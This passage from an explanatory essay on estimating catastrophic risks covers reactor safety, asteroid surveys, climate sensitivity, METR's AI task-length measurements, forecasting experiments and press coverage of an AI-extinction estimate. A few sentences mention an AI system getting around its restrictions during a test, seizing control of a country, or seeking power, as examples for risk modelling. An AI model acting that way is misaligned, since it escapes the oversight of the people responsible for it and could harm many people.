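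One approach is to test whether a model is stable. Modellers can vary the inputs or calculate Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order of adding them. If the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent model may still be wrong. Marsh's calculation of simultaneous false alarms would do well on this test because it has only two main inputs and treats them alike. But its assumption that the sensors were independent apparently made its result wrong by a factor of about 17,000.

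Testing a single step against new data is more informative. Researchers could give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare the difference in success rates with the risk model's prediction. If the model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 25% to 50%, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish that from no effect. The researchers have to make this comparison before they use the result to adjust the model, because a trial can't test a model that was adjusted to fit it. Volunteers may also behave differently from criminals, who choose their own targets and risk prison.

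The workshop's participants also wanted modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption and to revise the assumption when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. This would make it easier to tell whether a new estimate reflects a new observation or a change of mind.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend combining several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted the weather best. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so the weights would be another assumption. The weights matter less if the models all show the same precaution helping most, provided the models don't share a mistake.

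### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

Jackson and colleagues take particular inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the team, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team also found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, which regulators had focused on.

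In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It still recommended wider use of the method, and complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

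Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had analysed two plants of other designs and had not predicted this accident, but it had ranked accidents of this kind as more important than regulators thought.

The accident fit the study's estimate of the total meltdown rate less well. American power reactors had by then operated for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 2.5%. At ten times that rate, it would have been 22%. A meltdown was therefore about nine times as likely at the higher rate, which supports the review group's criticism, although a single event can't establish the true rate.

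The model's ranking was useful, although its overall probability was not. It is a weaker example of a model guiding research, because the people in charge had done little with the ranking before the accident. They had also ignored direct evidence. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

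After the 1979 accident, regulators paid much more attention to small leaks and operator training, and over the following years they made wider use of probabilistic methods. The accident seems to have been the main reason for these changes, although the study had given regulators reason to examine small leaks and operator training four years earlier.

### A list of asteroids

Researchers acted much sooner on estimates of the danger from asteroids. In the early 1990s, astronomers had found only a small fraction of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. They estimated from craters and the few known objects that about 2,000 were more than a kilometre across. Smaller asteroids strike more often, but they calculated that the large ones accounted for most of the expected deaths, because dust from a large impact could ruin harvests around the world.

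That calculation made large asteroids the obvious ones to look for first. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years, and in 2011 it announced that astronomers had reached 90%. The total turned out to be about 1,000, half the earlier estimate.

The surveys changed the risk estimate in a way that is easy to follow. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they had not found:

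1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000.

The model gave astronomers more reason to start with the large asteroids, and telescope observations then lowered the estimate from about 1 in 6,000. Some of that reduction depends on the assumption that the undiscovered asteroids are no more likely to hit the Earth than the others were.

Few other catastrophes allow such a survey. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can predict its path for a century. Intelligence agencies can't compile a complete list of people who might make a pathogen, and someone who has no plans to make one today may have them next year.

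Better data can raise a risk estimate, even for asteroids. In February 2025 the calculated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 3%, then fell almost to zero within about a week. Astronomers were measuring its orbit more accurately the whole time, which shrank the region that the asteroid might pass through. The probability rose while the Earth was still inside that region, because the Earth took up a growing share of it, and fell once the region no longer included the Earth.

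A good study reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular result can increase it. In the safeguard example, a buyer who gives the higher value a 10% chance and then gets an alarming result from the imperfect study should raise that chance to 31%. The buyer is then better informed but less sure which value is correct. Someone who judged research only by whether it narrowed the range would count this result as a failure.

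### Forty years of climate sensitivity

The opposite mistake is to count every narrower range as progress. In the example with three factors, a modeller could cut the product's range from 2,100 to 280 by deciding, without new evidence, that the widest factor spans 100 instead of 1,000. A successful study could produce the same output. Over their long history, estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, have narrowed in both ways.

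In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, was still using that range in 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, but returned to 1.5 in 2013 because of newer evidence. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 degrees, half the width of the 1979 range, and judged that this was at least 66% likely to contain the true value.

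This is more progress than Metcalf and Stock described when they conceded that 35 years of research had hardly narrowed the estimates. To narrow the range, the panel relied on several kinds of evidence, including measured warming since the nineteenth century, traces of ancient climates, and studies of clouds, rather than on agreement among climate models. The models available for the 2021 report gave sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, a wider spread than the previous generation's 2.1 to 4.7 degrees.

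Scientists still need a physical model to estimate climate sensitivity from the temperature of the last ice age. By 1990, comparisons of models had also shown that clouds caused much of the disagreement between them, which gave researchers a reason to study clouds. This is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that models guide research, though the research that followed took decades to produce results.

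How much the range narrows depends partly on how independent the lines of evidence are. Suppose three lines of evidence each give a range 3 degrees wide. If their errors are independent, averaging them gives a range of 3/√3, or 1.7 degrees. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the range is 2.4 degrees. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the 0.7-degree difference comes entirely from the scientists' judgement about shared errors.

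The progress was also greatest at the low end of the range, which matters least for a catastrophe. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 degrees of warming, and feedbacks of combined strength *f* multiply this by 1/(1 − *f*). The 1979 range corresponds to values of *f* from 0.20 to 0.73, and the 2021 range to 0.52 to 0.70, so the upper end has hardly moved. Pindyck's worry about climate-economy models was about extreme warming and the damage it would do, and a better estimate of sensitivity does not determine the damage function.

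### A test that AI systems outgrew

Some quantities are much easier to measure than any of these. METR, the non-profit whose measurements the *AI 2027* timeline model used, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed the estimates for two systems, with confidence intervals in brackets.

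| AI system | Original tasks | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The original set had few tasks too hard for this system, so it gave little evidence of where the system's ability ended. For GPT-5, the top of the interval remained about four times the bottom, but the estimate rose by 55%. Replacing and revising tasks had changed both what METR was measuring and how precisely it could measure it.

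Assumptions matter even here, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the rest. In a March 2026 note, METR reports that 80% of such estimates are probably within a factor of four of the true length, and that the published intervals leave out this source of error. Correcting for it might lower the results for the best systems by around 30%, but METR cannot rule out a correction of zero or of 60%. The narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore shows what the additional tasks contributed if their assumed lengths are right.

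The curve that METR fits to the results can also produce odd estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. In the note, changing the data so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its estimate from 12 hours to 9. The better record on easy tasks allowed a steeper curve, which reached 50% at a shorter task length.

METR can test this kind of assumption by leaving out one group of related tasks at a time, fitting various curves to the others, and checking how well each curve predicts the missing results. In the note's test, a curve with the same steepness for every AI system did best. An assumption that improves predictions in this way has some evidence behind it, even though it began as a guess. Models of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be tested this way, because there are no outcomes to compare with their predictions.

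The gain in precision did not last long either. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. If task length doubles every four months, the newest systems pass an upper bound of 2.3 times the current estimate in

log₂ 2.3 × 4 ≈ 5 months.

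In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article says that progress on tasks a computer can mark may not carry over to work of this kind.

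A model of AI catastrophe that takes task length as an input therefore needs new measurements several times a year. It also needs an assumption about how success on a test translates into danger, which testing more tasks cannot supply. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks can show that a system has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

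### From small losses to large ones

Catastrophes may be too rare to count, but smaller accidents happen often enough, and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook forecasts both. According to Harford, its AI forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, which nobody can check yet. But if smaller losses that they gave a 10% chance turn out to happen half the time, nobody should trust their estimates of larger losses without a correction.

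Good forecasts of small losses would be weaker evidence that the forecasts of large ones are good. Suppose that deaths in AI accidents follow a power law, a curve on which the share of accidents that kill more than *x* people falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵃ. If researchers have recorded 100 accidents that each killed at least a thousand people, and the best estimate of *a* is 1, its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, or 800,000 times the smallest accident in the record. The share of accidents that kill at least that many would then be

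- 1 in 53,000 if *a* is 0.8
- 1 in 800,000 if *a* is 1
- 1 in 12 million if *a* is 1.2.

The highest of these figures is about 230 times the lowest, even with data from a hundred disasters and assuming the curve has exactly the right shape. With ten disasters, the highest would be more than ten million times the lowest. As titotal found with terrorist attacks, a slight bend in the curve could matter more than either of these ranges.

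An average estimated from small losses can also be too low. On a power law with *a* equal to 1, accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of expected deaths. There are six such increases between a thousand deaths and a billion, so a record that stops at ten thousand covers only one of them and misses five-sixths of the expected total. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare, large losses matter this much, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

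Smaller accidents are more useful for finding out how a disaster might happen than for estimating its probability. Nobody could have worked out the yearly probability of a meltdown from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but the incident showed that operators might turn off the cooling when they most needed it. Similarly, an AI system that gets around its restrictions during a test reveals a fault that its developers can investigate, even if nobody is harmed. A modeller can use the incident to revise the probability of that step towards a disaster and look for the same weakness elsewhere.

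But some steps never occur in small accidents. No false alarm has shown what a leader would do after deciding an attack was real, and a thousand cyberattacks would not show whether an AI system could keep control of a country after seizing it. Preventing small accidents also removes the evidence researchers would use to estimate the risk of large ones. After ten years without accidents, they may not know whether the systems have become safer or the precautions work only against failures people have already seen.

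## What experiments show about numbers and human judgement

When a step towards catastrophe never occurs in smaller accidents, modellers have to rely on people's judgement of how likely it is. Psychologists have tested how well people estimate ordinary quantities, students' results and political events, and how others react to such estimates. No experiment tests how accurately anyone estimates the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, because there is no outcome to score the estimates against. The findings therefore apply to catastrophes only where similar conditions hold.

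### When splitting a question helps

For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and asked them to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the answers directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to the answer. The table shows the factor by which people were typically wrong, so a perfect answer would score 1. The quantities are for the United States unless stated otherwise.

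| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error of split estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
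| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six quantities above a million. People have little intuition for numbers that large. The middle half of the direct guesses about car accidents ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true figure. For these large quantities, dividing the error of the direct estimate by the error of the split estimate gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of roughly twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the two errors, not their ratio. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough that they could be due to chance.

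Splitting a question into parts made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. The middle half of the direct guesses for that question ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the middle half of the split estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. People typically got one of the parts, the population of the United States, wrong by a factor of two, so most of the error must have come from the other parts, which they found no easier than the original question.

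MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier experiments, from 1975 and 1988, that fit this pattern. Splitting had improved the estimates for all nine large and uncertain quantities, but for five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed, it had raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, a later study by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, applied the idea to recorded data instead of guesses. It separated the causes behind twelve series, such as airline revenues, before forecasting them. This more than halved the forecast error for the nine series that at least partly met the study's conditions, and made little difference for the other three.

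How much easier the parts have to be to estimate depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 100, or two powers of ten, and a modeller splits the question into four parts. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically √4 = 2 times the error of one part on the log scale, so splitting helps if people are typically wrong by less than a factor of 10 on each part. If the errors all go in the same direction, the combined error is four times the error of one part, so splitting helps only if people are typically wrong by less than a factor of 3.2 on each part.

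Direct estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe leave plenty of room for improvement, since the sceptical and concerned forecasters gave figures from one in a billion to 65%. But splitting the question worked for car accidents because people knew something about the parts, and it is doubtful that anyone knows how likely an advanced AI system is to seek power. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest comparing how much people disagree about the parts, their product and the whole, and splitting the question only if this reduces the disagreement. This check does not require knowing the correct answer, so a modeller of catastrophes could use it too, though people may agree and still be wrong, as they were about car accidents.

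The extreme quantities in these experiments were all large. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small quantities, such as the 1-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism next year, but did not test this. Splitting a small probability into steps would let people avoid estimating it directly, because four steps of 1% each multiply to 1 in 100 million. It could also make the answer far too low if people ignore how the steps depend on each other, as Nate Silver did when estimating Donald Trump's chance of winning the nomination.

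People were badly overconfident whether they guessed an answer directly or split the question into parts, but splitting did not make them trust their answers more. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33%, and 9% were, which is a slightly smaller gap.

In another experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, from 1991, people who had made two estimates of the same quantity by different methods generally settled on a figure between them. Someone who estimates the chance of a pandemic at 20% directly, and at 5% by breaking it into steps, would probably do the same without finding out why the two estimates differed.

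### Models with arbitrary weights

The best experimental support for made-up numbers comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. His 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* is about models that multiply each piece of information by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew the weights at random, deciding only whether each piece of information should count for or against.

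At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models that put random weights on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college averaged 0.39, and a model with equal weights reached 0.48. The gap was much smaller when clinicians used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis. The correlation was 0.28 for the clinicians, 0.30 for random weights and 0.34 for equal weights.

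The exact weights matter little when the pieces of information tend to point the same way. Take two test scores on the same scale with a correlation of 0.5. One model counts them equally, and the other counts the first score twice as much as the second. The correlation between the two models' totals is

(3 + 3 × 0.5) / √((2 + 2 × 0.5) × (5 + 4 × 0.5)) = 4.5 / √21 ≈ 0.98,

so the models rank applicants in almost the same order. Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. A formula at least combines it the same way every time.

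This worked because the experts already knew which information mattered and in which direction. Universities can learn this because they see many students succeed or fail every year, but nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes to learn from. Dawes's models also only had to rank people, whereas in a model that multiplies probabilities, a single bad guess can change the result tenfold.

The finding does carry over to some narrower tasks. An inspector could rank laboratories by adding up known risk factors, such as past accidents and staff turnover, with equal weights. Laboratory accidents happen often enough that researchers could check whether this ranking predicts them better than the inspector's overall impression. The ranking would not give the probability that an accident starts a pandemic.

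### How finely people can judge a probability

Some critics think that human judgement is never precise enough to justify a figure such as 7%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

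They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category and measured how much this increased the error. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The table shows the median increase in the score. The official terms are the seven that US intelligence analysts use, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the two-category scale to phrases such as "we assess", which say little more than that a claim is probably true.

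| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Using only two or three categories therefore discards information, but rounding to the official terms makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original errors were so small. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen gets an error score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.0049, about twelve times as much, although both forecasts were good.

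The results for low probabilities matter most for rare catastrophes, and they are mixed. For forecasts of up to 14%, rounding raised the superforecasters' median error by 32%. For forecasters as a whole, it lowered the median error by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a different scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman remarked that precision helped especially with very rare events, but these figures clearly support that only for the superforecasters.

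Even superforecasters did not show that they could distinguish between the probabilities at issue in the debate about AI. By a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could use about 11 equal categories of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. The two groups' medians for extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, 3% and 0.38%, would both fall into the lowest category. The difference between these figures matters a great deal to someone whose break-even probability is 1%, and a vague word would hide it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that either group could judge it correctly.

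The forecasts also had an average horizon of only 76 days. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but they say their data cannot show whether the same holds for forecasts several years ahead.

Practice and training help with questions of this kind. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved the accuracy of forecasts in the same tournaments by 6% to 11%. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgements. People who estimate catastrophe risks could take the same training, and learning to start from base rates or express less certainty would probably do them no harm.

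### How decision-makers respond to numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs' report told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. Giving him the number would have prevented that misunderstanding, but critics worry that people may mistake a numerical guess for a measurement.

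Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers make decision-makers keener to act, exaggerate their reactions to good and bad news, and reduce their interest in further information. They described a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of military aid to 208 national security officials and 1,458 members of the public. Some people read probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent number (65% for "likely"). Everyone then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and, separately, for waiting for more information.

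Numbers made the public more cautious, lowering their support for action by 0.45 points on average. Among the officials, the average drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Numbers had a clear effect on the officials in only one of the nine versions of the scenarios, a hostage rescue with middling odds. If the nine comparisons are independent, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result by luck alone. But a second group of 199 officials read only that version, and their support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

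These results count against the idea that numbers make people rush into action, but they do not show that numbers make people think more carefully. Readers may, for example, have taken "likely" to mean 80%, so 65% was less favourable than they had assumed.

The experiment also leaves out much of what critics of catastrophe models object to. In the hostage scenario, the analysts' estimates of whether the hostages were at the suspected location ranged from 50% to 80%, so officials did not have to interpret a figure like 0.1%. They read an analyst's judgement that was not based on a model. Pindyck complained that people trust a guess more once it has passed through a computer. Testing that would require giving everyone the same number and telling only some of them that a simulation had produced it.

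A second experiment supports the critics on a different point. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked officials and members of the public 35 questions about foreign policy, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases, especially if they were poor at the task. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure lowers their answer from 100% only to 95%, while "very likely" officially includes probabilities as low as 80%.

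This finding is compatible with the tournament's, in which precise numbers were more accurate than rounded ones, because the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in the tournament answered in numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, whereas the survey assigned people at random to use numbers or words. Precise estimates can therefore contain useful information even though asking for them makes some people too sure of themselves. This gives modellers who collect expert judgements a reason to train the experts before asking for figures.

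Stating a range is another way to avoid false precision, but some organisations fear that it will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate recognised that the figure was uncertain, but trusted it and its source only slightly less, if at all. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. This is encouraging for modellers who publish their ranges, but the ranges in these experiments were fairly narrow, and readers might react differently to one as wide as 0.001% to 7%.

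### A 10% chance of extinction in the press

News reports rarely include a range, and they sometimes omit other parts of a forecast. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, but the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him and gave one. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds…*, he then said that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

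Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* kept all of this and pointed out that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. Other reports changed something:

- The Romanian outlet Observator News dropped "more than" and gave the chance as 10%.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’ Within 10 Years*, also dropped it, and the article's summary added the words "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had set no such condition.
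- A CNN story in Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reversed the figure to "under 10%", though it kept the decade and his remark about present systems.
- L’Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, credited a 10% chance within ten years to Coxon.
- The Irish Times credited "more than 10 per cent" to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and moved the deadline to 2030, apparently combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

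The change of deadline matters more than the omission of the words "more than". The Irish Times used the football World Cup in the summer of 2030 as its deadline. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before then. On that assumption, the newspaper reported more than double the risk for that period. Hubinger was worried about systems that do not exist yet, so the share of the risk he would place before then could be quite different.

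The original figure may also have been less precise than it looked. Forecasters like round numbers. In the geopolitical tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points. Harford quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

These examples are not a systematic sample of the coverage, and they concern one man's opinion, so they can't show how journalists would treat a published model's output. A model would at least have given careful readers something to check. Hubinger did not explain in his post how he arrived at his figure, and Observator News, citing the BBC, noted that he had not explained in detail how AI systems might attack humanity.
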